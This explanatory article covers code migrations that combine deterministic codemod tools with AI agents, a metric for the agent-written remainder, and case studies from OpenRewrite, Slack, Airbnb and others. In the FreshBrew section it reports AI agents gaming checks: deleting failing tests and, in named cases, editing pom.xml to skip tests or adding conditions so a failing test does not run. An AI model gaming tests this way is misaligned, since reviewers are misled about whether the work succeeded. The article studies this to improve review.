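# Code changes made mostly by deterministic tools, with a small AI-written remainder reviewed separately

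## What the tool-applied part and the remainder of a code change are

Some systems split a code change between two programs. A deterministic tool, which always makes the same edits when given the same code and instructions, makes every edit that those instructions can express. An AI agent then writes whatever is still missing. The system keeps the agent's edits separate so that a person can read them closely and check the rest by quicker methods. This design suits migrations, in which a company moves its programs from an old version of a language, library or build system to a new one, because much of that work is the same edit repeated. It saves reviewers' time only if the agent's share stays small and a reader can judge that share without the repeated edits around it.

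### Diffs and pull requests

A program is a collection of text files, and programmers change it by editing the text. Version-control software compares the old text with the new and produces a diff, which is a list of the lines removed and added. If a single digit changes in a line, the diff lists the old line as removed and the new line as added. Some diff programs compare tokens instead of lines. A token is one word, number or symbol of the programming language, so `30 + x` has three tokens.

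Programmers save their edits in commits, which are labelled steps in the program's history. To add commits to the version everyone shares, they open a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The pull request shows the diff, the commits and the results of automatic checks. Usually one check builds the program, turning its text into something that can run, and another runs its tests. A second person, the reviewer, reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes.

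In *Large-Scale Changes*, an account of how Google edits its shared code, Hyrum Wright calls reviewing large commits tedious and even error-prone. Google's tooling splits such changes into smaller pieces, which are tested and reviewed separately.

### Rules and syntax trees

A deterministic tool applies a rule, also called a recipe or codemod, that specifies which code to find and how to rewrite it. The simplest rule is a search-and-replace on the text, but this often fails because a function's name can also appear in a comment or inside a longer name, and one call can span several lines. More capable tools therefore first turn the text into a syntax tree, in which every piece of code is a node that holds smaller pieces. For example, a function call becomes a node with the function's name and a list of arguments, the values that the caller passes in. A rule can then match every call to a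 function `fetch` whose second argument is a number, however the programmer laid out the code.

OpenRewrite, an open-source tool that many teams use for Java upgrades, also stores the spacing of the original text and the type of each name, meaning the kind of thing the name stands for, according to its *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)*. Storing the spacing lets the tool print a file back without disturbing lines it had no reason to change, which keeps the diff short. Storing the types helps it distinguish calls that look the same. OpenRewrite's *Type attribution for recipe authors* gives the example of two logging libraries whose calls both read `log.info()`, which a raw text search can hardly tell apart.

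Next.js' *Codemods*, the upgrade guide for a framework for building websites, lists about twenty rules for changing code automatically. One deletes the prefix `unstable_` from the names of functions that have since become stable. Another updates calls to `cookies()`, which used to return its result immediately but now makes the caller wait for it. In most of the guide's examples, this rule adds the code that waits. Where it cannot determine the exact fix, it leaves a comment that starts with `@next-codemod-error`, and the program will not build until someone removes the comment.

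Deterministic tools leave some edits undone on purpose. The first convention in OpenRewrite's *Recipe conventions and best practices* is "do no harm", which means a recipe should not make an edit unless it can establish that the edit is safe. For example, one OpenRewrite recipe renames local variables but skips any new name that might clash with another, and it does not rename the fields of a class because other programs may refer to them. The skipped edits are the remainder, which somebody else has to write. The conventions also require a recipe to give the same result for the same code and settings. The recipe's author has to ensure this, and a careless author can break it by letting information leak from one file to the next.

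### Why confine an agent to the remainder

An AI coding agent is a language model with access to files and commands. It takes a request in ordinary language, edits the code, runs the build and the tests, and tries again if they fail. It could make the mechanical edits too. Next.js offers a command that has an agent run the codemods, complete the remaining migration and verify the result. According to Next.js, this command gives the agent the migration guides and the codemod command.

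Mechanical edits are best left to the tool because a machine can check them against the rule. A replay check reruns the recorded rule on the old code to confirm that it produces exactly the submitted edits. The Bitcoin Core project does this for its scripted commits. A pass proves that no person or AI added anything else to those edits. The rule itself could still be wrong, so a person has to read it once, but not check each of the 40 or 4,000 places where it applied. An agent's edits don't come from such a rule, and a second run on the same request may produce different code, so a person has to read every edit.

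Engineers at Bloomberg, the financial-data company, divided the work the same way when they set out to migrate thousands of repositories (a repository is the stored code of one project). Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe the approach in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*. They used deterministic steps for whatever had to be reproducible or auditable and gave the model only what varied from one repository to the next. As models improved, they let the model generate more but never let it verify the changes. Review was in short supply. Two months or more after the pull requests opened, the teams that owned the code had not decided on well over half of them in each of the two campaigns, partly because the migrations were not urgent.

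Agents' code gets little review elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of agent-written pull requests in a sample of popular repositories, though a maintainer can look at a pull request without leaving a comment. If attention is this scarce, it makes sense to focus it on code where a person or a model chose what to write.

The gap between reviewers' trust in people and their trust in agents also seems to be widest for a kind of edit that deterministic tools do well. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They asked about a refactoring, which changes the code's structure but not its behaviour, that had already passed the automatic tests. If the author was human, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept it without further explanation, compared with 19.7%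 if the author was an AI. This was the widest gap for any type of change in the survey. The survey always asked about the human author first, and Rahman and colleagues treat the difference as an upper bound on the effect of authorship. They compared AI only with people, so the figures do not show how reviewers would treat a codemod's output. Some respondents did ask for something close to it, including one who wanted a rule that AI refactorings be "narrow and mechanical".

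The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* ask contributors to state which portions of a change a tool affected and to include the tool's input, such as a rule script or the prompts. The guidelines don't cover purely mechanical edits such as renaming a variable. When a tool can generate a contribution automatically, contributors should expect scrutiny in proportion to how much of the code it generated.

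### Measuring the remainder

The process has three states. P is the original code. The tool runs its rules on P and produces T(P). The agent, or a person, edits T(P) until the change is complete, and the result is F. The mechanical part is the diff from P to T(P), and the remainder is the diff from T(P) to F. Dividing the size of the remainder by the size of the whole change gives the remainder ratio:

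remainder ratio = |diff(T(P), F)| / |diff(P, F)|

where the bars stand for the size of a diff in some unit.

In an invented example, a program calls a library function, `fetch`, that downloads a web page and gives up after a time limit. The old version of the library takes the limit in seconds and the new one takes it in milliseconds, so every limit in the program must be multiplied by 1,000. Forty calls contain the limit as a plain number, and the program also defines a constant, `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30`. A rule can multiply plain numbers, so the tool rewrites the 40 calls and changes the constant to 30000. Three more calls pass a name instead of a number, so the rule leaves them alone and the agent rewrites them.

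| Code | P | T(P) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 calls with a number | `fetch(url, 5)` | `fetch(url, 5000)` | `fetch(url, 5000)` |
| The constant | `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30` | `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30000` | `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30000` |
| 2 calls with a variable | `fetch(url, wait)` | `fetch(url, wait)` | `fetch(url, wait * 1000)` |
| 1 call with the constant | `fetch(url, DEFAULT_TIMEOUT)` | `fetch(url, DEFAULT_TIMEOUT)` | `fetch(url, DEFAULT_TIMEOUT * 1000)` |

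Excluding the line that selects the new library version, the whole change has 44 edits, and the agent wrote 3 of them. The remainder ratio is 3/44, or about 7%.

The last edit in the table is wrong. The tool had already converted the constant, so the agent's multiplication converts it again and sets the limit to 30,000,000 milliseconds, which is over eight hours. A reviewer given only the remainder sees `* 1000` added to three calls, in a change whose purpose is to multiply time limits by 1,000. The constant's definition reveals the mistake, but it is in the mechanical part. The reviewer could look the constant up and find 30000, but nothing in the remainder gives a reason to. Tests may well pass, since the limit only matters when a server fails to answer. That call needed no edit, and leaving it unchanged would have made the ratio 2/43, or about 5%. A small ratio is therefore no evidence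 that the remainder is correct.

The 7% figure also depends on counting edits. Each edit here replaces one line, so counting removed and added lines gives the same share, 6 out of 88. But if the 44 edits lie in 12 files and the agent touched 3 of those files, the ratio is 25% in files. If the tool's work is one commit and the agent's another, it is 50% in commits. If the agent also adds a 60-line test, the ratio rises to 45% in lines but only 9% in edits. Published figures use all of these units, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its unit. Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, count tokens for a related measure, the share of a change that known operations explain, which is one minus a ratio of this form.

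The ratio also becomes unreliable as a share of the work when the agent edits places that the tool has just changed. Suppose the agent replaces the number in each of the 40 converted calls with a named constant. The remainder grows to 43 edits while the whole change still has 44 (not counting the definitions of the new constants), so the ratio rises to 98%, although the tool found and correctly converted all 40 calls. Or suppose the rule also converted 10 calls to an unrelated function that happens to be named `fetch`, and the agent reverted them. Those 10 places are the same in P and F, so they are not in the diff between P and F, but they still count towards the remainder. The ratio becomes 13/44, about 30%. With 50 such mistakes it would be 53/44, above 100%.

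### Completing and independent remainders

Remainders of the same size can relate to the tool's work in quite different ways. A completing remainder finishes the tool's work, and without it the code does not build or does not work. For example, the Next.js codemod marks some `cookies()` calls with a comment, and the edits needed to finish migrating those calls are a completing remainder. An independent remainder adds something the tool's edits don't need, such as an extra test or a fix for an old bug that the agent found along the way.

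The difference determines whether the tool's guarantee applies. A rule's author may have good reason to say that the rule keeps working code working, but that assurance covers T(P) only if T(P) is a finished program, which it is not when the remainder is a completing one. OpenRewrite's *Java LST examples* warn that a recipe can produce grammatically valid Java that does not compile, for instance because it uses a variable before defining it. OpenRewrite's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* describes the same problem within a single migration. The recipe for moving to Java 17 runs 180 smaller recipes, some of which make sense only in combination. For example, one changes the code's references to a library and another adds the library itself, so committing only one of them breaks the program.

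So with a completing remainder, nobody can usefully test the mechanical part alone. The first version that should work is F, which contains both sets of edits, so a test failure there may come from the tool's edits, the agent's edits, or the combination, as with the doubly converted constant. In the timeout example, T(P) builds successfully because seconds and milliseconds are both numbers, but two calls now time out a thousand times too soon. A successful build is therefore not enough to show that a remainder is independent.

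### Keeping the remainder apart

Teams isolate a remainder in three ways:

- The tool can leave comments in the code at each place it could not convert, and the agent then works through them.
- The tool's edits can go into one commit and the agent's into the next, so that a reviewer can open either diff alone within the same pull request.
- The two parts can go into separate pull requests, each with its own description and its own approval.

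Programmers were separating changes along similar lines well before agents existed. The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* tells contributors who move code between files not to modify it in the same patch, so that reviewers can see the actual differences. Google's *Small CLs* (a CL is Google's counterpart of a pull request) recommends keeping refactorings separate from new features and bug fixes, except for small cleanups. The programmer Kent Beck goes further in *Structure & Behavior PRs*, arguing that a pull request should change either structure or behaviour, never both, and carry a label that tells reviewers which. Beck expects reviewers to approve the structural ones quickly, but he offers the idea as something to try for a week, not as a finding.

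Under these conventions, the code should also work after each change. The Linux kernel rules require it to build and run after every patch in a series, because developers tracing a bug may stop at any point in the history and test the code there. Google likewise wants the whole system to keep working after each CL. An independent remainder can follow the tool's edits in its own commit or pull request, but a completing remainder would leave a broken version in between. To avoid that, a team has to rejoin the two parts before merging, which removes the boundary between them from the shared history.

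## Java version upgrades with OpenRewrite and AI agents

Java 8 came out in 2014, and a great deal of software still runs on it. Moving a program to Java 17 or 21 often requires code changes, because later versions removed parts of the standard library and blocked access to internals that some programs used. The program's dependencies, the outside libraries it relies on, often need upgrading at the same time. For example, version 3 of Spring Boot, a framework for web applications, runs only on Java 17 or later. A single library with no compatible release can stop the whole program from building.

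### How OpenRewrite runs an upgrade

OpenRewrite builds a syntax tree of the repository in memory, including types and spacing. Recipes edit this tree, then OpenRewrite turns it back into text and overwrites the files that changed. It keeps nothing between runs, so each run starts again from the files on disk. Building the tree can fail because recording a name's type may require looking it up in another project. If it fails, the repository gets no mechanical edits.

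The recipe for Java 21, `UpgradeToJava21`, runs 19 other recipes, listed in *Migrate to Java 21* by Moderne, the company behind OpenRewrite. One does the entire upgrade to Java 17, another changes the Java version in the build settings, and another replaces `new Locale(..)` with `Locale.of(..)`. According to OpenRewrite's *Migrate to Java 21*, `UpgradeToJava21` replaces outdated calls only where there is a clear way to migrate them.

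Some of the 19 recipes tidy code that would have run on Java 21 anyway. One turns a chain of `if` and `else` branches into a `switch`, a more compact way to choose between cases. In Moderne's example, this removes 11 lines and adds 6. Edits like these make the whole change larger, so they lower the remainder ratio without reducing the agent's work.

Another recipe replaces calls to `Thread.stop()` with a statement that raises an error. The method used to halt a thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, but since Java 20 it has raised the same error itself, so the edit matches what the new Java would do. But a program that relied on stopping a thread can no longer do so, and because the code still compiles, the agent gets no build error that would prompt it to look there. Someone who reads only the agent's edits won't learn that the program lost this ability.

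### One upgrade step and what the rule leaves undone

The guide OpenRewrite's *Migrate to Java 17* includes an example with `BigDecimal`, Java's type for exact decimal numbers. Older code tells a `BigDecimal` how to round by passing an integer, where 1 means "round down". Newer code passes a named value instead. The recipe makes these two edits, among others:

```java
// before
bd.divide(bd2, 1);
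bd.divide(bd2, 1, 1);

// after
bd.divide(bd2, RoundingMode.DOWN);
bd.divide(bd2, 1, RoundingMode.DOWN);
```

In the longer call, the first 1 is the number of decimal places and has to stay. The rule can change only the second 1 because the two are separate arguments in the tree.

The same run edits `pom.xml`, where Maven, a common Java build tool, keeps a project's settings and dependencies. In the guide's example, the recipe changes the Java version from 1.8 (another name for Java 8) to 17. It also adds two dependencies for JAXB, a library that converts between Java objects and XML. OpenRewrite adds them only if the program uses JAXB, which Java 11 removed from the standard library.

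OpenRewrite also lists the recipe's known gaps. Some build plugins generate Java code from web service descriptions, and people have to update those plugins by hand. The recipe doesn't cover several other libraries that Java no longer includes, such as CORBA (an old system for calls between programs) and JavaFX (a toolkit for user interfaces). It also misses some of the outdated calls that Java's scanner reports. A company that uses a different JAXB implementation may have to remove the one the recipe added.

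A person or a model could close some of these gaps by writing another rule, so that the tool makes those edits too. Until then, the guide advises inspecting the diff after the run, fixing by hand whatever the recipe could not migrate, and committing the results. Following this literally puts the tool's edits and the manual fixes in the same commit.

### The FreshBrew benchmark

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenRewrite with AI agents on whole programs, using 228 public repositories. The researchers started with the 30,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub that use Maven, of which 6,554 built and passed their tests on Java 8. They dropped every project that also built on Java 17, which left 1,746 that needed real work. From these, they kept the projects with a permissive licence and test coverage (the share of a program's lines that its tests run) of at least 50%.

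An upgrade succeeds in FreshBrew if it meets three conditions:

- The program compiles on the new Java version.
- All the original tests pass, unmodified.
- Test coverage falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

The coverage condition guards against reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. An agent can get a build to pass by deleting a failing test or the code it tests, both of which tend to lower coverage. May and colleagues chose the threshold after classifying 50 upgrade attempts by hand. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5%, and every drop above 5% came from reward hacking. In many other cases of reward hacking, the drop stayed below 5%, so the condition misses some.

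Seven models ran as agents, each with up to 100 steps to read and write files, run the build and tests, and search the web. For the OpenRewrite baseline, May and colleagues ran `UpgradeToJava21` once on each of 159 repositories, with no repairs afterward. OpenRewrite could not build the tree for another 69 repositories because of their build settings or dependencies, and May and colleagues counted these as failures.

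| Method | Compiles on Java 17 | Tests also pass | Success on Java 17 | Success on Java 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite, all 228 repositories | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| OpenRewrite, only the 159 with a tree | 78.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 24.9% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
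| Arcee Coder-Large | 51.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 | 59.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

For Java 17, OpenRewrite's changes compiled in 124 repositories, and the upgrade succeeded in 16 of them. In the other 108, T(P), the code as the tool leaves it, compiled but was not a finished upgrade. Most of OpenRewrite's failures outside the 69 therefore happened in the tests, after the program had compiled.

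May and colleagues note that OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, not to run unattended, so they expected it to do worse than agents on complete upgrades. When a library doesn't work with the new Java version and has no obvious replacement, OpenRewrite makes the edits it has rules for and leaves the library to a developer.

The agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the tests in about 144 repositories but succeeded in only 119, because coverage had dropped too far in the other 25. OpenRewrite had no such failures. In one project, Gemini edited `pom.xml` so that the build skipped the two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 added a condition to a failing test so that it would not run on newer versions of Java.

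Both are small edits, and an upgrade changes `pom.xml` anyway, so a reviewer could easily overlook the skipped tests among the new version numbers. If a deterministic tool had committed the version numbers separately, the exclusion would be one of the few edits left in that file's diff, which is a good reason to split the changes this way. May and colleagues did not try this, since their agents wrote every edit.

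The absolute rates call for caution because May and colleagues removed the easy projects and ran each agent only once per repository. They also suspect that popular, well-tested repositories include many libraries, which are often harder to upgrade than applications. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Running the rules first and an agent second

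*MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined rules with agents, whereas FreshBrew only compared them. It used 300 repositories chosen for their size and difficulty, and scored two kinds of upgrade from Java 8 to Java 17. After a minimal upgrade, a repository must build and pass its tests on Java 17, with the same test names and at least as many test cases as before. A maximal upgrade must also move the dependencies to their latest major versions. OpenRewrite's Java 17 recipe alone achieved 16.33% of the minimal upgrades and 2.00% of the maximal ones.

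In the hybrid system, a program looks up the newest version of each dependency in a database and writes it into `pom.xml`. This usually breaks something, because new versions of a library rename or remove functions that the old code calls. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 then repairs the build and the tests. It is told not to restore the old versions, though that would often be the easiest repair. The remainder left to the agent completes the upgrade, and it could be large, because the deterministic step changes only version numbers and none of the Java code.

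The hybrid completed 53.33% of the maximal upgrades, the same rate as an agent that looked up the versions in the database itself, without a deterministic step. The hybrid made 11% fewer model calls, averaging 52.55 per repository compared with 59.22 for the pure agent. Call counts don't measure how much code either one wrote, since a single call may read a file, start a build or rewrite a whole class.

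Some evidence suggests that a model's strengths can overlap with what rules already do. In *JMigBench*, Amin, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral's coding model Codestral 45 short functions to convert from Java 8 to Java 11, working alone and with one attempt at each. Five results (11.11%) matched the reference answer exactly, and all five were trivial substitutions that a recipe can make. The model removed none of the outdated terms in the functions that used CORBA, which OpenRewrite's recipe doesn't cover either. However, Amin and colleagues wrote the functions with ChatGPT's help and never compiled the output, and Codestral is a weak model by late-2026 standards. The result therefore doesn't predict how well an agent will handle the hard changes that recipes leave behind, but it is a reason to check that work.

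*Dissecting the Performance Gains in Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a commercial tool that works in the same order as the hybrid. Amazon Q first checks that the program builds and passes its tests on the old Java version. Deterministic tools then change the code, and Amazon Q builds and tests the result on the new version. If errors appear, an AI debugger edits the code and rebuilds until they are gone or it reaches a limit on attempts. AWS has said the product uses parts of OpenRewrite.

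AWS gives an example with Springfox, a library that generates documentation for web services. After Amazon Q removed Springfox from `pom.xml`, the build failed because a file still used its `Docket` class. An older version of the debugger tried to put Springfox back, while the newer one rewrote the file to use a different library, SpringDoc. A reviewer has to know that Springfox is gone to judge that rewrite. If the deterministic tools had removed it, the agent's diff would show the rewritten file but not the deletion that made the rewrite necessary.

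Amazon Q Developer gives customers a summary and a diff to check before they accept the changes, according to AWS's *How Amazon Q Developer transforms code for Java language upgrades*. Since June 2025, customers have also been able to split an upgrade into steps for more detailed review, as AWS announced in *Amazon Q Developer launches Java upgrade selective transformation in CLI (Preview)* (2025). But the steps come from the upgrade plan, and AWS does not describe separating the edits made by rules from those made by the model.

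Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot App Modernization* describes a tool for the code editor Visual Studio Code that also runs OpenRewrite first and then has GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, fix what remains. In Microsoft's instructions, the user approves the OpenRewrite step and the repair loop separately, so T(P) can be saved before the repairs begin. After the repairs, Copilot checks the dependencies for known security flaws and tries to fix them. A security fix that the upgrade didn't need is an independent remainder, and it ends up in the same pull request. The final summary gives the number of lines changed, but Microsoft doesn't mention a split between OpenRewrite and Copilot.

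The finished code also doesn't show which edits came from OpenRewrite and which came from Copilot. GitHub's guide to the tool shows `new Locale("EN")` becoming `Locale.of("EN")`. One of the 19 recipes in `UpgradeToJava21` makes that edit, but Copilot could have written identical code.

*Modernizing legacy Java project using GitHub Copilot App Modernization* (jorgebalderas, 2025) is a walkthrough of upgrading a sample veterinary clinic application from Java 8 to Java 21. The resulting pull request changed 30 files in 12 commits. After the tool had finished, a person trying to run the program found two problems that the rules and the repair loop had missed. The tool did not notice that the script that downloads the right version of Maven needed updating, because it ran Maven directly instead of through the script. The application also failed to start, because the build file still contained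 a setting that the new Spring Boot no longer accepts. Copilot fixed both problems when asked.

Microsoft has since made the order less strict. Its *Modernize Java apps by using GitHub Copilot modernization in the cloud agent* describes an agent that writes a plan and carries it out with one commit per step. Within each step, the agent may use OpenRewrite "if helpful". A commit can therefore mix a recipe's edits with the agent's own. Unless someone saves the code right after the recipe runs, nobody can compare T(P) with the final version or calculate the remainder ratio.

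### Why a success rate is not a remainder ratio

The benchmarks score each repository as all or nothing. Suppose an upgrade needs 300 edits, and the rules correctly make all of them except one, which is to replace a library that has no release for Java 17. The tests fail, so the repository counts as a failure, although the remainder ratio is only 1/300, or about 0.3% of the edits. If every repository in a benchmark were like this, the rules would score 0% despite making nearly all of the edits. Conversely, a combined system could upgrade every repository with the agent writing almost all of the code, for a success rate of 100% and a remainder ratio close to 100%.

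In 16 of FreshBrew's 228 repositories, the OpenRewrite recipe succeeded alone, so T(P) was already a finished upgrade by the benchmark's standard and the remainder was empty. In the 69 without a tree, OpenRewrite did nothing, so the remainder was the whole upgrade. The other 143 could need anything from one more edit to hundreds.

How many repositories need further work after the recipe runs depends heavily on what counts as a complete upgrade. In MigrationBench, the same recipe left nothing more to do in 49 of 300 repositories when a minimal upgrade was enough, but in only 6 when the dependencies had to be current.

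The success rate of a combined system also depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues ran their hybrid with four models. Each started from the same repositories after the same deterministic step, so the remaining work was the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 6.33% of the maximal upgrades, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53.33%.

None of these benchmarks or product descriptions measures how much of the final change the agent wrote. AWS tested its newer debugger on 62 large applications and reported a success rate 85% higher than the old one's, but didn't give either rate. It also reported that a customer saved 42% of the time a manual upgrade would take. These figures are useful to a buyer, but they don't help a reviewer estimate how much agent-written code to expect.

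*Automated Upgrades and Migrations*, a newsletter article that draws on experience of such upgrades at the software company SAP, guesses that OpenRewrite's recipes made more than 80% of the changes in Amazon's upgrades. This is the closest figure to a remainder ratio, and the remainder would be less than 20%, but the article doesn't define a "change", so it's unclear what the percentage measures.

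The agent's share would not be hard to measure. If a tool runs its rules first and commits the result before the agent starts, version control can count the lines that the rules and the agent each changed. OpenRewrite already records which recipe changed which file. Liu and colleagues have published the full record of their agents' runs on the 300 repositories, including the commands, so other researchers could try to reconstruct the agent's share.

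## Slack's test conversion, where the tool marked what it could not convert

In the Java upgrades, agents found the unfinished work mainly through build errors and failing tests. The messaging company Slack used a more direct method in a project that ended in 2024. Its deterministic tool wrote a comment wherever it could not convert a line, and a language model then completed the file. The model was Claude 2.1, which Anthropic announced in November 2023. It is very weak by late-2026 standards, so its success rates don't show what current models can do.

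Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* describes a project to convert more than 15,000 tests from one testing library, Enzyme, to another, React Testing Library. Slack builds its interface with React, a library for making web pages out of components such as buttons and menus. It had to convert the tests to upgrade React, because Enzyme does not support React 18. Slack expected that rewriting them by hand would take over 10,000 hours.

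The two libraries have no one-to-one mapping. An Enzyme test works on the component itself, while a React Testing Library test works on the page that the component produces, as Gergely, in *The Pulse*, explains. Programs store that page as a tree of elements called the DOM. An invented test of a counter, which should show 1 after a click, might look like this in each library:

```jsx
// Enzyme
const wrapper = mount(<Counter />);
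wrapper.find('button').simulate('click');
expect(wrapper.find('p').text()).toBe('1');

// React Testing Library
render(<Counter />);
await userEvent.click(screen.getByRole('button'));
expect(screen.getByText('1')).toBeInTheDocument();
```

The Enzyme test requires the paragraph (`p`) to read "1". The new test accepts a "1" in any element on the page, so it checks slightly less. Whether that matters depends on what the test was meant to check, which a rule can't determine from the code.

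### What the rules converted

Slack's tests used 65 different Enzyme methods. The most common, `find`, appeared 13,244 times, more than four times as often as the next. It accepts several kinds of argument, including a text pattern, a component type or a set of properties. Programmers also often chain it with other methods that narrow the result. Slack wanted every automatic edit to be correct, so each variation needed its own narrow rule.

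The tool read only the test file, which did not contain enough information for some edits. React Testing Library can find an element by its role on the page, such as "button", or by an ID that programmers add for testing. The right choice depends on which of these the component puts on the page.

Slack wrote rules for 10 methods and a few other common patterns, then stopped. For every line that still needed work, the tool added a comment with suggestions and links to documentation. The process did not use a model at first. Slack gave the tool to its front-end teams and told them to run it, then convert the rest by hand.

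The rules converted 45% of the code in the files Slack selected for evaluation. That would leave a remainder of about 55%, though Slack doesn't say whether it counted lines, calls or something else.

### What the model received

The final pipeline took each test file through these steps:

1. The rules convert what they can and add comments about the rest.
2. The pipeline runs the original Enzyme tests and saves the page that each one produces.
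3. The model receives the original file, the partly converted file, the saved pages and a list of instructions. It returns a complete new file.
4. The pipeline runs the new tests.
5. If they fail, the model can try again with the error messages.

The saved pages gave the model information the rules had lacked. The instructions listed ten required tasks, such as keeping the same number of tests, and seven to follow where they applied. Slack says the partly converted code and its comments greatly reduced nonsensical conversions. It reports that its changes to the process together improved on the model alone by 20–30%, but it gives no separate figure for the comments.

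A developer could convert a file on demand in two to five minutes, and nightly jobs handled hundreds of files. The pipeline sorted the converted files into four groups by the share of their tests that passed: 100%, 50–99%, 20–49% and under 20%. Developers could then start with the files closest to completion. People checked all the generated code before merging it.

### Why the comments did not isolate the remainder

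Because the model returned the entire file, it could rewrite lines that the tool had already converted. Slack told the model not to change anything beyond the listed tasks, but describes no check that enforced this.

Some of the tasks also required edits away from the comments. For example, the model had to wrap each component in a `Provider`, which supplies it with shared data, unless the test already did so. That changes the line that renders the component, and rendering calls were among the first patterns the rules covered. Slack also told the model to prefer searches by role over searches by test ID, so it might have had to replace any search by test ID that a rule had produced.

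The boundary became even less clear on a second attempt. Slack's *Enzyme to RTL codemod*, the guide to the version that Slack released publicly in 2024, shows that the second prompt contains the model's first attempt, the test errors and the saved pages, but not the tool's version of the file. The model therefore had no direct way to tell which lines had come from a rule.

The comments marked code the rules could not convert, but the model's edits could be anywhere in the file, so a reviewer who read only the marked places could have missed some of those edits. Finishing a conversion also normally includes deleting its comment, which removes the mark.

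The released tool saves the rule-converted file and each of the model's attempts as separate files, so a reviewer can diff them to see exactly what the model changed. A team could also commit the rule-converted file before calling the model, much as Bitcoin Core keeps its scripted edits in their own commits.

A count of the remainder in these files should exclude the tool's comments. Deleting them changes no code, but counting those deletions would inflate the remainder ratio, as reverted edits do. Slack did not publish such a count.

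### What Slack's percentages count

Slack gives several success rates, which measure different things:

| Method | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 45% | Code converted in files selected for evaluation |
| Model alone | 40–60% | "Conversion success", with no stated denominator |
| Rules and model | 80% | Content converted accurately in nine files |
| Rules and model | 22% | Test cases that ran and passed, about 500 of 2,300 in 338 files |
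| Adoption | About 64% | Files the tool ran on, out of all files converted |

The most often repeated figure, 80% converted, comes from nine files, three each of easy, medium and high complexity, which both the model and Slack's developers converted. Slack graded the results on imports, rendering, program logic and the checks in each test. The other 20% of the content needed manual work. InfoQ's *Slack Combines ASTs with Large Language Models* misapplied the figure in its headline, reporting that Slack had automatically converted 80% of 15,000 unit tests.

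The difference of 35 percentage points between 45% and 80% may not be the model's contribution. Slack doesn't say that it graded the same files in the same way both times, and the model may have rewritten some of the 45%.

The 22% comes from a much larger sample and is a better estimate of how often a developer received a working test. It can be far below 80% because a single mistake can make a test fail. If errors fell at random on one line in five, only about 11% of ten-line tests would have no errors. A bad import can also stop every test in a file from running, including those the model converted correctly. ZenML's *AI-Powered Hybrid Approach for Large-Scale Test Migration*, a summary of Slack's project, reports that every test passed in 16% of the 338 files.

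Slack also presents the 22% as a saving in developer time, but this is only a rough estimate. People still had to read the passing tests, and a nearly correct failing test may be quicker to repair than to write from scratch. The adoption figure shows that developers often tried the tool, but not how much of its output they kept.

A passing test is also weaker evidence here than in the Java upgrades, where the original tests checked the new code. At Slack, the model rewrote the tests, and a test that checks nothing will pass. The pipeline's count of test cases could reveal a missing test, but not one that checks less than before, like the counter test that accepts a "1" anywhere. A reviewer has to compare the old and new tests to notice the weaker check, which is harder if the diff leaves out the lines converted by rule.

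### The same conversion without a rule-based pass

Airbnb, the home-rental company, later converted nearly 3,500 test files between the same two libraries, using language models throughout. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, which Airbnb published in March 2025, reports that the conversion took six weeks, compared with an estimated year and a half by hand.

A program had the model convert each file, then ran the tests, a style checker and a type checker. Whenever a check failed, the program sent the errors and the latest version of the file back to the model, up to a set number of times. Most of the simple and moderately complex files passed within 10 attempts. For harder files, Airbnb gave the model more context, including the component's code, good tests from the same project and up to 50 related files.

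The first full run completed 75% of the files in four hours and left nearly 900 unfinished. Engineers then looked for common failures, picked 5 to 10 files that showed each one, adjusted the prompts and scripts until those files passed, and reran the remaining files. After four days of this, 97% of the files were complete. Some of the others had been through 50 to 100 attempts, so the engineers finished the last files by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed versions.

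These percentages count whole files that passed every check, so they aren't comparable with Slack's 80%. The last 3% isn't a remainder ratio either, because the model also wrote the conversions in the other 97%. With no rule-based edits to set aside, a reviewer would have to treat the whole conversion as the remainder.

Airbnb also marked unfinished work with comments, but used them to track each file's progress. Its scripts added a comment to each file that began with `MIGRATION STATUS`, followed by structured data. In Covey-Brandt's example, the conversion is done, 8 of 10 tests pass, and the style and type checks are pending. Engineers could rerun all the files stuck at one stage with a single command. The comment shows which stage an unfinished file has reached, but not which lines need attention.

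By 2026, agents needed much less help. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) describes how the work-management company removed Enzyme using OpenAI's Codex, with up to four agents working at once on different directories. The prompt was five sentences long, and most of the more elaborate set-ups Asana tried made the results worse. The job took about a week and a half of engineering time and cost about $12,000 in model use and infrastructure. Asana published the account as part of a partnership with OpenAI.

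Gergely learned from Asana that it had started with more than 4,000 Enzyme files in 2024 and had already converted about a quarter of them, partly by choosing the easiest. It had also improved the shared code that its tests depended on. Asana attributes much of the agents' success to the good examples and conventions already in its code.

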